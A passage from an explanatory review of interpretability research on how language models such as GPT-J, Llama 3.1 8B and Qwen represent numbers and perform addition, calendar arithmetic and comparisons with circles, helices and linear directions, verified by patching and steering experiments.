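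The formula also works less well outside addition and subtraction. For dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0, the nine PCA components had a larger effect than the helix. GPT-J's activations must therefore contain information about numbers that these tasks require and the helix does not capture.

### Working a sum on the clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add using the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had named. In this algorithm, the model places both numbers on the helix, adds their angles on every circle to get the helix for the sum, and reads the answer from it. The angles for 37 + 28 are as follows.

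| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 28 | Sum of the angles | What it tells about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 100.8° | 234° | 65 or 165 |

The model stores cosines and sines, though, and adding angles in that form takes multiplication:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

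sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the circle with period 10, 37 is at (−0.31, −0.95) and 28 is at (0.31, −0.95). The formulas give (−1, 0), which is at 180°, the angle for 5. Adding the two vectors instead gives (0, −1.90), which points to 270°, halfway between the two original angles. Some small networks start from this halfway angle, and their MLPs then double it. This method is called the Pizza algorithm.

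An idealised model could find the answer by scoring each candidate n with the sum of cos(2π(65 − n)/T) over the four periods T. The right answer, 65, scores 4. Its neighbours 64 and 66 score only 1.12, but 55 and 75 score 3.81, because they match 65 on every circle except the one with the longest period. If a noisy model works this way, its most common error should be to miss by exactly ten.

GPT-J's mistakes fit well with addition on a helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by 10 and 27.9% were too high by 10. Answers that were too low by 10 were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into an answer. Zhou and colleagues found that every error the commercial models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made in their test was a multiple of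 10. This is consistent with the models representing numbers on circles, but the evidence comes only from their answers.

The numbers 65 and 165 fall at the same point on the circle with period 100 but at different points on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found many neurons whose effect on the possible answers has a period near 200, which may also help the model tell such numbers apart.

A model could add using the line alone, but the line would have to be extremely precise. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's representation of 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997 and used it to add. This method got less than 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. An R² of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, so a sum of two numbers is typically off by about 2.2, far more than the half unit that rounding can correct. A circle with period 10 has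 to separate only ten positions, so the same amount of noise does much less harm.

### Which parts of GPT-J do the adding

The researchers located the steps with two kinds of patching. In activation patching, they gave one attention head or MLP the output it has on the correct prompt, and recorded how much the right answer's logit rose. Path patching does the same but lets only the direct route from that component to the logits change. A component with a large total effect but a small direct one mainly supplies later components. The results suggest the following order in GPT-J, whose layers run from 0 to 27:

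- Eleven attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token.
- The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, with some help from four heads in layers 15 to 18.
- The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers, along with five heads, most of them in layers 24 to 26.

Patching only 20 of the 448 heads achieved 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs achieved 95%. At some layers, replacing the last token's activation with a nine-term helix for the sum did more to restore the right answer than keeping 27 PCA components of the real activation. Since the helix has only a third as many terms, this is good evidence that the model represents the sum on a helix.

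GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly when the researchers kept 4,587 of its neurons (about 1%) intact and set the rest to their averages. The inputs to these neurons follow waves in a, b and a + b with the same periods as the helix. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the accuracy. Neurons up to layer 18 mostly follow a and b, while later ones mostly follow a + b.

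How the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn two helices into one remains unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric formulas above, but could not isolate them. The helix for the sum also has a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method. This qualification is significant because Llama is by far the best of the three at addition.

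### Many narrow rules instead

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already described two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, quite differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which also covers Llama 3 8B and 70B. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a general method. One neuron in Llama 3 8B is strongly active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, these include the right answer, 158, and about thirty wrong ones. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a particular remainder. Each rule slightly raises the logit of the right answer, which ends up highest because more rules contribute to it than to any other number.

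For each of the four basic operations, the team took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 later layers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required only a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated a neuron and the prompts the rule covered, which means many of the rules are approximate.

They then deleted all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the prompts covered by that type fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. In another test, they deleted neurons whose rules applied to a given prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than deleting the same number of important neurons whose rules didn't apply.

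The team also examined why the model gets some sums wrong. More rule neurons applied to these sums than to the ones it got right, but together they raised the correct answer's logit slightly less.

### How far the two accounts agree

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. The rule "the first number is even" can also be described as a position on the circle with period 2. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 selects one angle on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that responds to a range of results could be responding to the peak of a wave with a long period. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a part but consider them only a partial view of the mechanism. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites both studies as evidence that general-purpose models represent numbers on several circles.

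Feucht and colleagues showed how such neurons can work together in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of the neurons there, in separate groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 10 is active for sums at intervals of ten, so on its own it looks like a narrow rule. Each neuron also adds to the activation in its own fixed direction on the circle with the matching period. The contributions of a group add up to a vector that points to the angle of the sum.

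Deleting these 28 neurons reduced Llama's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while deleting all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for calendar questions. On those questions, deleting just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. The Clock account predicts this shift because the circle with period 2 separates each number from its neighbours.

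Llama's MLPs may also supply the missing multiplication. Each of their neurons computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results, whereas a neuron in GPT-J computes only one sum. If one sum depended only on the first number and the other only on the second, the neuron could produce a term such as cos α cos β. But for plain addition, Feucht and colleagues found that both sums in all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the neurons don't compute the formula's terms this cleanly.

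The accounts still differ on whether the model has a general method. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to it, and that the rules often fail to apply where they should. A perfect Clock would have no such gaps, but one built from a few dozen imprecise neurons would have some, and would then be hard to distinguish from a set of rules. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model may contain both heuristics and exact computation. For two-digit sums in Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence seems to favour a shared set of circles, produced by neurons that each seem to follow a rule.

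### Peaks that don't guarantee a circle

Later work has weakened one of the original arguments for the helix. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in word vectors that predate transformers, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. A peak therefore doesn't show that a model can use the last digit of a number.

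The team gives a construction that explains why a peak at period 2 does not guarantee that one cutoff can separate even numbers from odd ones. In a small version of it, each number is a point on a line. Each pair of numbers (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on) is a fixed step further along than the last, and the odd number in each pair is 1 further along than the even one. With a step of 0.1, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 are at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, while 1, 3 and 5 are at 1, 1.1 and 1.2, so one cutoff separates even from odd. With a step of 0.7, the even numbers are at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 and the odd ones are at 1, 1.7 and 2.4, so no cutoff works. The peak at period 2 is equally high in both cases because the odd numbers are still 1 further along on average.

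An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger Fourier peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from the LSTM better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. Pretrained language models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters passed this test almost perfectly for periods 2, 5 and 10. These results confirm that large models have usable circles, but they also mean that the case for the helix depends on the patching experiments rather than the Fourier plots.

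### Models that write one digit at a time

A more serious limit appears in models that split numbers into digits. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the subspace that determines the answer in Llama 3.1 8B and in Gemma 4 12B, which writes its answers digit by digit. They ranked each subspace's directions by how closely they matched the Fourier circles. In Llama, patching only the 11 best matches produced 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, patching the 11 best matches produced 23% and patching the remaining 11 produced about 7%. The full effect appeared only when they patched both sets together.

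Those percentages exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the subspace has 16 dimensions in Llama and 22 in Gemma, so 11 directions are a larger share of it in Llama. In a clearer, more direct test, the team set the Fourier coordinates to those of a chosen number, and that number became Llama's top answer in 52% of cases. In Gemma, the rate stayed near chance, at about 5%, at every layer and token they tried. Both models have visible periodic structure, but only Llama's answers depend on it much.

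Gemma still represents the whole answer before writing it. Nine of the 22 dimensions match the directions its output layer uses to choose between digits. Juan and colleagues swapped only the other 13 dimensions between results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the next digit changed to the other number's.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3 4B handles carrying when it adds three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates each carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the quantity for the hundreds place is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. A small error in 1.51 would not change the carry, but at 0.98 a little noise is enough to produce a carry that shouldn't be there. The model's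 errors do cluster near such thresholds, and most are off by one in a single digit.

This differs from GPT-J, whose errors were unrelated to carrying, but GPT-J handled short numbers as single tokens and produced the whole answer in one step. The evidence for Qwen also comes mainly from probes and plots of the final layer. The team used the probes to detect and correct wrong digits, which shows that the right information is present. They didn't change the carry inside the model to see whether the digit changed too.

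A model can represent numbers well and still fail to add numbers with more digits than those in its training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports a case in which training improved how well a probe could read remainders from a model's activations, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers.

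## Adding months and weekdays: the circle and the base-10 sum

The circles that Llama uses for plain addition have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. Months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7, so the natural guess is that a model answers "what month is six months after August?" on a circle with a period of 12. If January is at 0° and each month adds 30°, August is at 210°. Adding 180° for six months gives 390°, which is the same angle as 30°, the position of February.

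Engels and colleagues showed in 2024 that models store months on a circle, and that changing a month's position on it changes the answer. Two years later, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B nevertheless does the addition elsewhere, computing 6 + 8 = 14 before converting 14 to February.

### Moving August around the circle

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is", with every starting month and every interval from one to twelve months. They used a similar set for weekdays. They counted an answer as correct if the right month or day had the highest score among the months or days.

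| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing, so having the circle is not enough to solve the problems. Of Mistral's 19 errors on months, 17 were exactly one month too early. Oddly, both larger models failed when the same kind of problem was written as plain arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

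For the intervention, the team took the activations at the starting month's token, reduced them to five dimensions with PCA, and trained a linear probe to map them onto the ideal circle. They then built a new activation for a month m of their choice:

h_new = h̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(m) − PWh̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation at that token over all prompts, W holds the five PCA directions, and P is the probe. P⁺, its pseudoinverse, converts a point on the circle back into PCA coordinates. The new activation therefore equals h̄ except in the plane of the circle, where it lies exactly at month m. For the prompt "Six months from August is", moving the point to 270° should make the model start from October and answer April.

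The team measured how much such edits favoured the new answer over the original one, in 294 cases for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, editing the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new month. The effect dropped around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the starting month to the last token.

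Editing the circle usually worked better than copying the first five PCA components, but the comparison gave the circle an advantage. The PCA edit left the rest of the activation in place, including any second copy of the original month, while the circle edit replaced the rest with an average. The experiment shows that the circle's plane contains enough information to specify the month, but it doesn't show that the model uses only that plane.

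A further test on Mistral moved the weekday point to 2,100 positions, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The angle largely determined which day the model named. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines the separate question of whether ordinary text ever puts activations between two days.

The plane that the sparse autoencoder found without labels also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new weekday ahead of the original by 2.01 logits on average, compared with 2.58 for a probe trained on the task. At layer 6, the layer 8 probe had no effect, but the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32. This is good evidence that the plane is part of the model's own representation and isn't a by-product of training the probe.

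All of these edits changed the starting value. Engels and colleagues observed the representation of the answer but did not edit it. At the last token in layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything that depended on the starting day alone or the interval alone, and the remainder formed a clear circle of answers. They suggested that the late MLPs might add angles, as in the Clock or Pizza algorithm, and concluded more broadly that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

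The interventions don't establish that conclusion. If moving the point from August to October changes the answer from February to April, the model reads the starting month from the circle. It could then get April either by rotating the point half a turn or by looking up October as month 10 and adding 6.

### Does the model have trouble passing December?

If the model adds months by rotating around a circle, going six months forward from August to February is no harder than going from January to July. If it uses ordinary addition, August plus six months is 8 + 6 = 14, and the model needs an extra step to turn 14 into 2, the number for February.

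Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions of the form "What month is six months after August?", with intervals of up to two full cycles. The model was right 100% of the time when the starting month's number (January is 1) and the interval added up to 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. The gap was similar for hours on a 24-hour clock (100% and 61%) and for weekdays (95% and 65%).

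The gap depends heavily on the wording, so it is weaker evidence for the extra step than it looks. With intervals of up to twelve months, 78 of the 144 questions run past December. Llama 3.1 8B answered about two thirds of those correctly in the wording that Feucht and colleagues used, while Llama 3 8B got 77 of the 78 right with the "calendar math" wording. The difference between the two versions of Llama can't explain much of this, because Llama 3.1 8B also reaches 95% on all 144 questions when they are worded as calendar math. Some prompts evidently make the conversion much easier, so evidence for a hidden sum has to come from the model's internals.

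### Where six and August meet

The team first located the calculation with distributed alignment search (DAS). As an example, take "six months after August" as the counterfactual prompt and "three months after January" as the original, whose normal answer is April. Each patch at the last token should have a different effect:

- Patching the starting month gives three months after August, which is November.
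- Patching the interval gives six months after January, which is July.
- Patching the answer gives February.

The team used DAS to search for a small subspace for each of these at every layer, before and after the MLP. The search used only questions the model answers correctly, and the team tested the resulting subspaces on 512 held-out prompt pairs. At layer 18, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was as follows.

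| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Interval, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Eight dimensions were enough for months and weekdays, while hours and plain addition needed 14 to 16. Just after the MLP, IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points. Changing the starting month to August at that point is too late to affect the answer, because the MLP has already combined the original month with six.

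The timing is the same in all four tasks, even though the team trained DAS separately on each. The subspaces for different tasks also overlap far more than random ones would, most strongly around these layers. Plain addition is a partial exception, because DAS couldn't cleanly separate its two inputs before the MLP.

If the MLP at layer 18 rotated a point around the month circle, the answer's circle should appear there. Feucht and colleagues looked for it with the kind of probe Engels and colleagues had used. They found the starting month's circle at that month's token across many layers, but they couldn't reliably find the answer's circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

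The probe could have missed a weak circle at layer 18 in Llama, because it searched only the five directions with the most variance. Engels and colleagues had already noted that the answer's circle in Mistral doesn't show up in the leading PCA components. They had to subtract the effects of the two inputs to see it.

### Carrying 14 from one kind of question to another

A more decisive test uses the fact that sums of 2 and 14 both correspond to February. These sums are the same point on a circle of months, but if the model computes a base-10 sum, they are different numbers until it converts the result to a month.

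Feucht and colleagues took the activation at the end of "6+8=" and patched it into a question about months, restricting the patch to the combined answer subspaces of the two tasks. If layer 18 holds a plain number, the later layers should convert 14 to February. For months, the patch produced the expected answer about as often as the model correctly answers normal questions with sums in the same range. Across months, weekdays and hours, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40%. The model never answered "14" to the month questions, so the patch didn't just carry over the token that the addition prompt was about to produce.

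The team also patched in the other direction to test what a month question produces by itself. They inserted the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition prompt, and Llama wrote 14, not 2 or "February". In more than 60% of cases, the patch produced either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high, and it never made a month more likely. The model also distinguished sums that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21 for September, which a circle with period 12 could not separate.

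Llama answers some month questions wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. When the same method was applied to wrongly answered month questions, 63% of the patches still produced the correct sum in the addition prompt. This suggests that in many of these cases the model adds correctly but fails to convert the sum to a month. The other 37% are ambiguous, because the model may have added wrongly or the patch may have failed.

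The team calls the answers that are too high by 100 an echo. A patch from "six months after August" raises the probability of both 14 and 114, and 114 sometimes ends up more likely than 14. The team's explanation is that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place because answering calendar questions never requires it. The circles make this confusion likely because their periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same angle on every circle.

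The weekday results depend on a numbering chosen after seeing the data, unlike the month results, which follow calendar order with no adjustment. Patching from weekday questions into addition prompts gave sums consistently 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. Steering gave the most consistent results when Saturday was counted as 0. The two numberings agree on the last digit for sums from 10 to 16, which run from Saturday to Friday in the first numbering, but they differ below 10. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

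### Steering months with circles learned from sums

The patches show that month questions and sums share a representation, but not what form it takes. To find out, the team trained probes on the last token of addition prompts, none of which involved months, to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for each period. If the model uses the same Fourier features for calendar questions, the probes' directions should also steer its answers to those questions.

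To steer a question towards a new sum n′, the team first reads the current position on the circle with period T:

ŝ = w_sin·h + b_sin

ĉ = w_cos·h + b_cos

r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²)

The angle for the new sum is θ = 2πn′/T, and the edit is

h_new = h + (αr sin θ − ŝ) w_sin/|w_sin|² + (αr cos θ − ĉ) w_cos/|w_cos|²

The subtracted terms remove the old position, and the others write in the new one. The edit is applied to one direction at a time, so the probes afterwards read a point at angle θ, at α times the original distance from the centre. (The sine and cosine directions for most periods are close to perpendicular, so the second step hardly disturbs the first.)

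For "six months after August", steering the sum from 14 to 3 should change the answer from February to March. The team used five circles for months, and each must be rotated by a different angle.

| Period | Angle for 14 | Angle for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° |
| 5 | 288° | 216° |
| 10 | 144° | 108° |
| 20 | 252° | 54° |
| 50 | 100.8° | 21.6° |

Averaged over all prompts, the edits moved probability to the intended month, and they also worked for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The probes were fit only on addition, so this transfer is hard to explain unless the tasks share at least part of these circles.

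The strength of the edit is a reason for caution. The team set α to 10, which puts the point at ten times its original distance from the centre, probably well outside its normal range. Results also varied between prompts. Steering "seven months after January" worked for most targets, while steering "three months after January" largely failed. Feucht and colleagues conclude that the Fourier features at layer 18 may not fully override what the later layers compute. The model could also be using other information about the sum, such as its approximate size or a copy outside these planes.

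### The same neurons for sums and calendars

Llama does much of its plain addition with 28 neurons, which connect this representation to the model's parameters. Feucht and colleagues found them by measuring how much of each layer 18 neuron's output direction lies in the answer subspace for a task. Their cut-off selected 28 neurons for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the neurons selected for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28 for addition, except one for hours.

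They then edited only these neurons, or only the others in the same MLP. The table gives the accuracy for intervals of up to one cycle.

| Task | No edit | All other neurons set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |

To add months, the model barely needs any neurons in this MLP other than these 28. But it still does much better than guessing when the 28 are set to zero, so other layers or neurons must help. Reversing the neurons' signs hurts performance more than setting them to zero. One would expect this of components that write a position on a circle, because a reversed contribution pushes the sum toward the opposite side of the circle instead of only making it less clear.

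The effect also appears with other wordings, though the model does poorly on some of them. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% on a question about the month of a birthday. The alternative wordings didn't include the 2024 "calendar math" prompt, on which Llama easily handles sums that go past December.

One shared neuron, with period 10, responds to the last digits of the two numbers being added, whatever the unit of time. It responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, because both are 6 + 7. It also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00, where the last digits are again 6 and 7.

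Neurons also separate the two inputs more cleanly on clock questions than in plain addition. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and in plain addition both sums respond to both numbers. For hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one sum that responds mainly to the starting hour and another that responds mainly to the interval. In one neuron with period 5, for example, one sum is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product picks out a combination of the two inputs, which adding angles requires.

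### Edits to direction and length, layer by layer

In the account so far, the model represents the starting month at the month's own token in the early layers and the result at the last token in later layers. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, checked this order in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the "calendar math" prompts and similar ones for weekdays and a twelve-hour clock.

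They made two kinds of edit at each layer. To edit an input, they added the difference between two months' average activations to the starting month's token, or the difference between two intervals' averages to the interval's token. To edit the answer, they grouped prompts by the model's answer and added the difference between two groups' averages to the last token. Input edits worked mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and answer edits mainly in the last third. The switch came at about the same depth in all three tasks.

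In "Six months from August is", changing August to October therefore works early, and changing February to April works late. This is consistent with both rotation and base-10 addition. The answer averages can't be used to distinguish them because they mix different sums. Of the twelve questions whose correct answer is February, one has a sum of 2 and eleven have a sum of 14.

Haim and McNamee then changed an activation's direction and length separately. To change the direction, they replaced it with the average direction for the target and kept the original length. This worked at the last token in the late layers. Changing only the length had almost no effect anywhere. "Direction" here means the direction of the whole activation, across thousands of dimensions, and has no special connection to the angle on the month circle.

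The result for the last token makes sense because the model ranks possible next tokens by their dot products with the final activation. Rescaling the activation multiplies every dot product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

Direction-only edits to the inputs had little effect at any layer, which is harder to explain. Engels and colleagues had changed answers by resetting the starting month's position in a single plane, and replacing the whole direction with October's average should change that position too. The explanation based on the final ranking doesn't apply to a token in the middle of the prompt. This negative result shouldn't count against the circle until someone runs both edits on the same model.

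### Training the circles instead of the answers

If the model relies on decimal circles, making them more accurate should make its answers more accurate. Todd and colleagues tested this in November 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same method they used for character counts. They extended the month questions to sums as high as 96, or eight years. The untrained model answered 36.3% of these correctly.

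They first trained a small update to the model's weights on the correct answers, using only sums of up to 24. This raised accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles for the sum more regular, although the training did not target them. At layer 18, the R² of the fit to an ideal circle rose by an average of 0.23 for periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, but by only about 0.04 for other periods.

Next, they trained the model on the circles without using the answers. They changed only the MLP in layer 4 and scored the activation at the last token in layer 18. They used eight planes, two for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, with one for the starting month and one for the interval. For "six months after August", the targets on the circles with period 10 are 216° for six and 288° for August, the eighth month. These add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the angle for 14. Only the two inputs had targets,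 so the model still had to add them and convert the sum to a month.

| What the training aimed for | Correct answers, sums up to 96 |
|---|---|
| No training | 36.3% |
| Correct months | 71.9% |
| Ideal circles in the Fourier planes | 73.3% |
| Ideal circles in random planes | 28.4% |
| Fourier planes with the values shuffled | 10.2% |

In the last two rows, random planes made the model slightly worse, and putting the numbers in the wrong order on the right planes made it much worse. So the benefit depends on both the planes and the arithmetic order of the values.

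The near tie between answers and circles is less certain, because both figures come from the best of many training settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%. In matched settings, circles did somewhat better on average (57.5% against 54.6%), and their lead was clearer on sums above 36. Training on where numbers belong on the circles therefore seems to generalise further than training on the month to answer.

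However, the improved circles don't explain the whole gain. Copying the trained model's activations into the original model within only the eight planes raised accuracy from 36.3% to just 37.3%. Copying them along the 16 directions of greatest difference between the two models recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore have changed something else that the later layers need, outside those planes.

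Training on the correct answers helped only when the trained MLP was in about the first 14 layers, which surprised Todd and colleagues. This is also in some tension with the hidden sums that Feucht and colleagues found, because if many errors come from converting a correct 30 into the wrong month, the repair should come after layer 18. A slightly imprecise representation of 30 may be good enough for an addition prompt, where 30 only has to score higher than the other numbers, but not for the conversion to a month.

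### What survives of the 2024 claim

Feucht and colleagues confirmed the circles in Llama 3.1 8B, finding them at the token of the starting month and, in later layers, at the last token. The 2024 intervention results also still hold. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a position on the circle is enough to determine which month or day the model starts from.

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add on the circle, at least with the wording that Feucht and colleagues used. The best evidence is the patch that makes the model give 14 for "six months after August", because 14 and 2 share the same position on a circle of twelve months. The circle in the answer's representation, which in 2024 had suggested that the model adds by rotation, more likely appears when the model converts the sum back into a month.

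The question is still open for the models in the 2024 study. Feucht and colleagues didn't repeat their patches on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, and they warn against assuming that other models work the same way. They also tested only forward steps, so models could use a different method for questions such as "four months before July".

These results strengthen the wider argument of Engels and colleagues that some features need more than one dimension. The circles with periods 5 and 10 need two dimensions, as the month circle does, and there is better evidence that Llama calculates with them than with the month circle. Nobody has yet traced how the model converts between the two kinds of circle, first turning August into 8 and then turning 14 into February.

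## Comparing two numbers along a straight direction

A model needs only the sizes of two numbers to decide which is larger, and a position along a straight line is enough to represent size. Addition requires the numbers' last digits, which circles represent well. Several teams have changed the numeric values in open-weight models by pushing activations along a single direction. In September 2026, one team traced a comparison in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct from the two numbers to the answer. Qwen represents the numbers on a curve, but for this task it seems to use little more than one direction through that curve.

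### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited facts that Llama 2 had learned in training, such as Karl Popper's birth year. They asked the model when each of 1,000 people was born and recorded an activation at each name. They then used partial least squares regression, which, unlike PCA, finds directions that vary with the model's answer. Seven directions predicted the birth year with an R² of 0.91.

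They then added a multiple of one direction at a time to the activations around a name, in five neighbouring layers. The table shows the birth year Llama 2 13B output for Popper, who was born in 1902, after edits along two of the directions. The largest edit they tried has size 1.

| Size of the edit | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction | 1815 | 1619 | 1882 | 1902 | 1902 | 1932 | 1932 | 1941 |
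| Fifth direction | 1880 | 1882 | 1882 | 1902 | 1929 | 1957 | 1968 | 2012 |

The first direction tracks birth years best, but edits along the fifth change the answer more smoothly. Similarly, the regression predicted the elevation of places poorly (R² 0.43), yet edits to elevation had one of the most consistent effects. Across 100 places, the rank correlation between the size of the edit and the model's answer was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for population.

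Rank correlation is a lenient measure because it depends only on whether larger edits give larger answers. The model normally puts the population of the German town of Zittau at 40,000, but upward edits raised this to 7.5 billion, about the population of the Earth. The directions are also not very specific to one property. In Llama 2 7B, edits aimed at one property changed other properties almost as consistently (0.53 on average, against 0.65 for the intended property). The gap was wider in the 13B model, at 0.58 against 0.85. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may share a general small-to-large direction between properties. Some of the overlap is legitimate, though, because people born later tend to die later.

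### Changing who was born first

A direction that changes the birth year a model states may not affect how the model compares two people's birth years. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They found the main birth-year direction with the same kind of regression, added a multiple of it at the second person's name, and counted how often the answer changed between yes and no.

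In Llama 3 8B, edits to birth and death years changed the answer far more often than edits along a random direction. The difference was much smaller for latitude, but the unedited model answered only 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly, so it had little ability for the edits to disrupt. The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers, and their success depended heavily on their strength.

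The score counts every changed answer, in either direction. An edit that makes Messi's birth year later should change answers only from "no" to "yes", so counting the two kinds of change separately would have been a stricter test. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not examine how the models compare the two years after retrieving them.

### The unproven curve in GPT-2

By contrast, in an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) explained the comparison in detail but gave no causal evidence about the geometry. They prompted the smallest GPT-2 with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. GPT-2 assigned valid years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

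Attention heads copy the start year to the last token, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then make later years more likely. No single neuron can do this, because each neuron always raises the scores of the same years and lowers the scores of the same others, varying only in strength. Together, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly compute "greater than".

The inputs to these MLPs lie along a curve, ordered by start year. But deleting the directions PCA found hardly affected the model's performance, and removing all the year information that a linear probe could read from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 64.7 points. Hanna and colleagues wrote that "our experiments struggle to prove this causally". GPT-2 may still use the curve if it holds a second copy of the year elsewhere.

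### From two numbers to one answer in Qwen

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied both the geometry and the mechanism in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct one solved example and then an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". Without any intervention, Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. Their account of the mechanism has five steps.

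1. At the first number, the residual stream after layer 13 represents its size along a direction u. The position along u rises with the number, roughly in proportion to its logarithm.
2. In layer 14, an attention head at the second number attends to the first, whatever its value, and copies its size. The copy lies along a new direction, v₁.
3. The second number's own size already lies along another direction, v₂. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so the residual stream now holds both sizes as a point on a plane.
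4. Neurons in the layer 14 MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges.
5. Neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these results into a comparison that works for all two-digit numbers. They write the outcome, "first" or "second", along a single direction.

As a formula, the point on the plane is

x = f₁(y₁)v₁ + f₂(y₂)v₂

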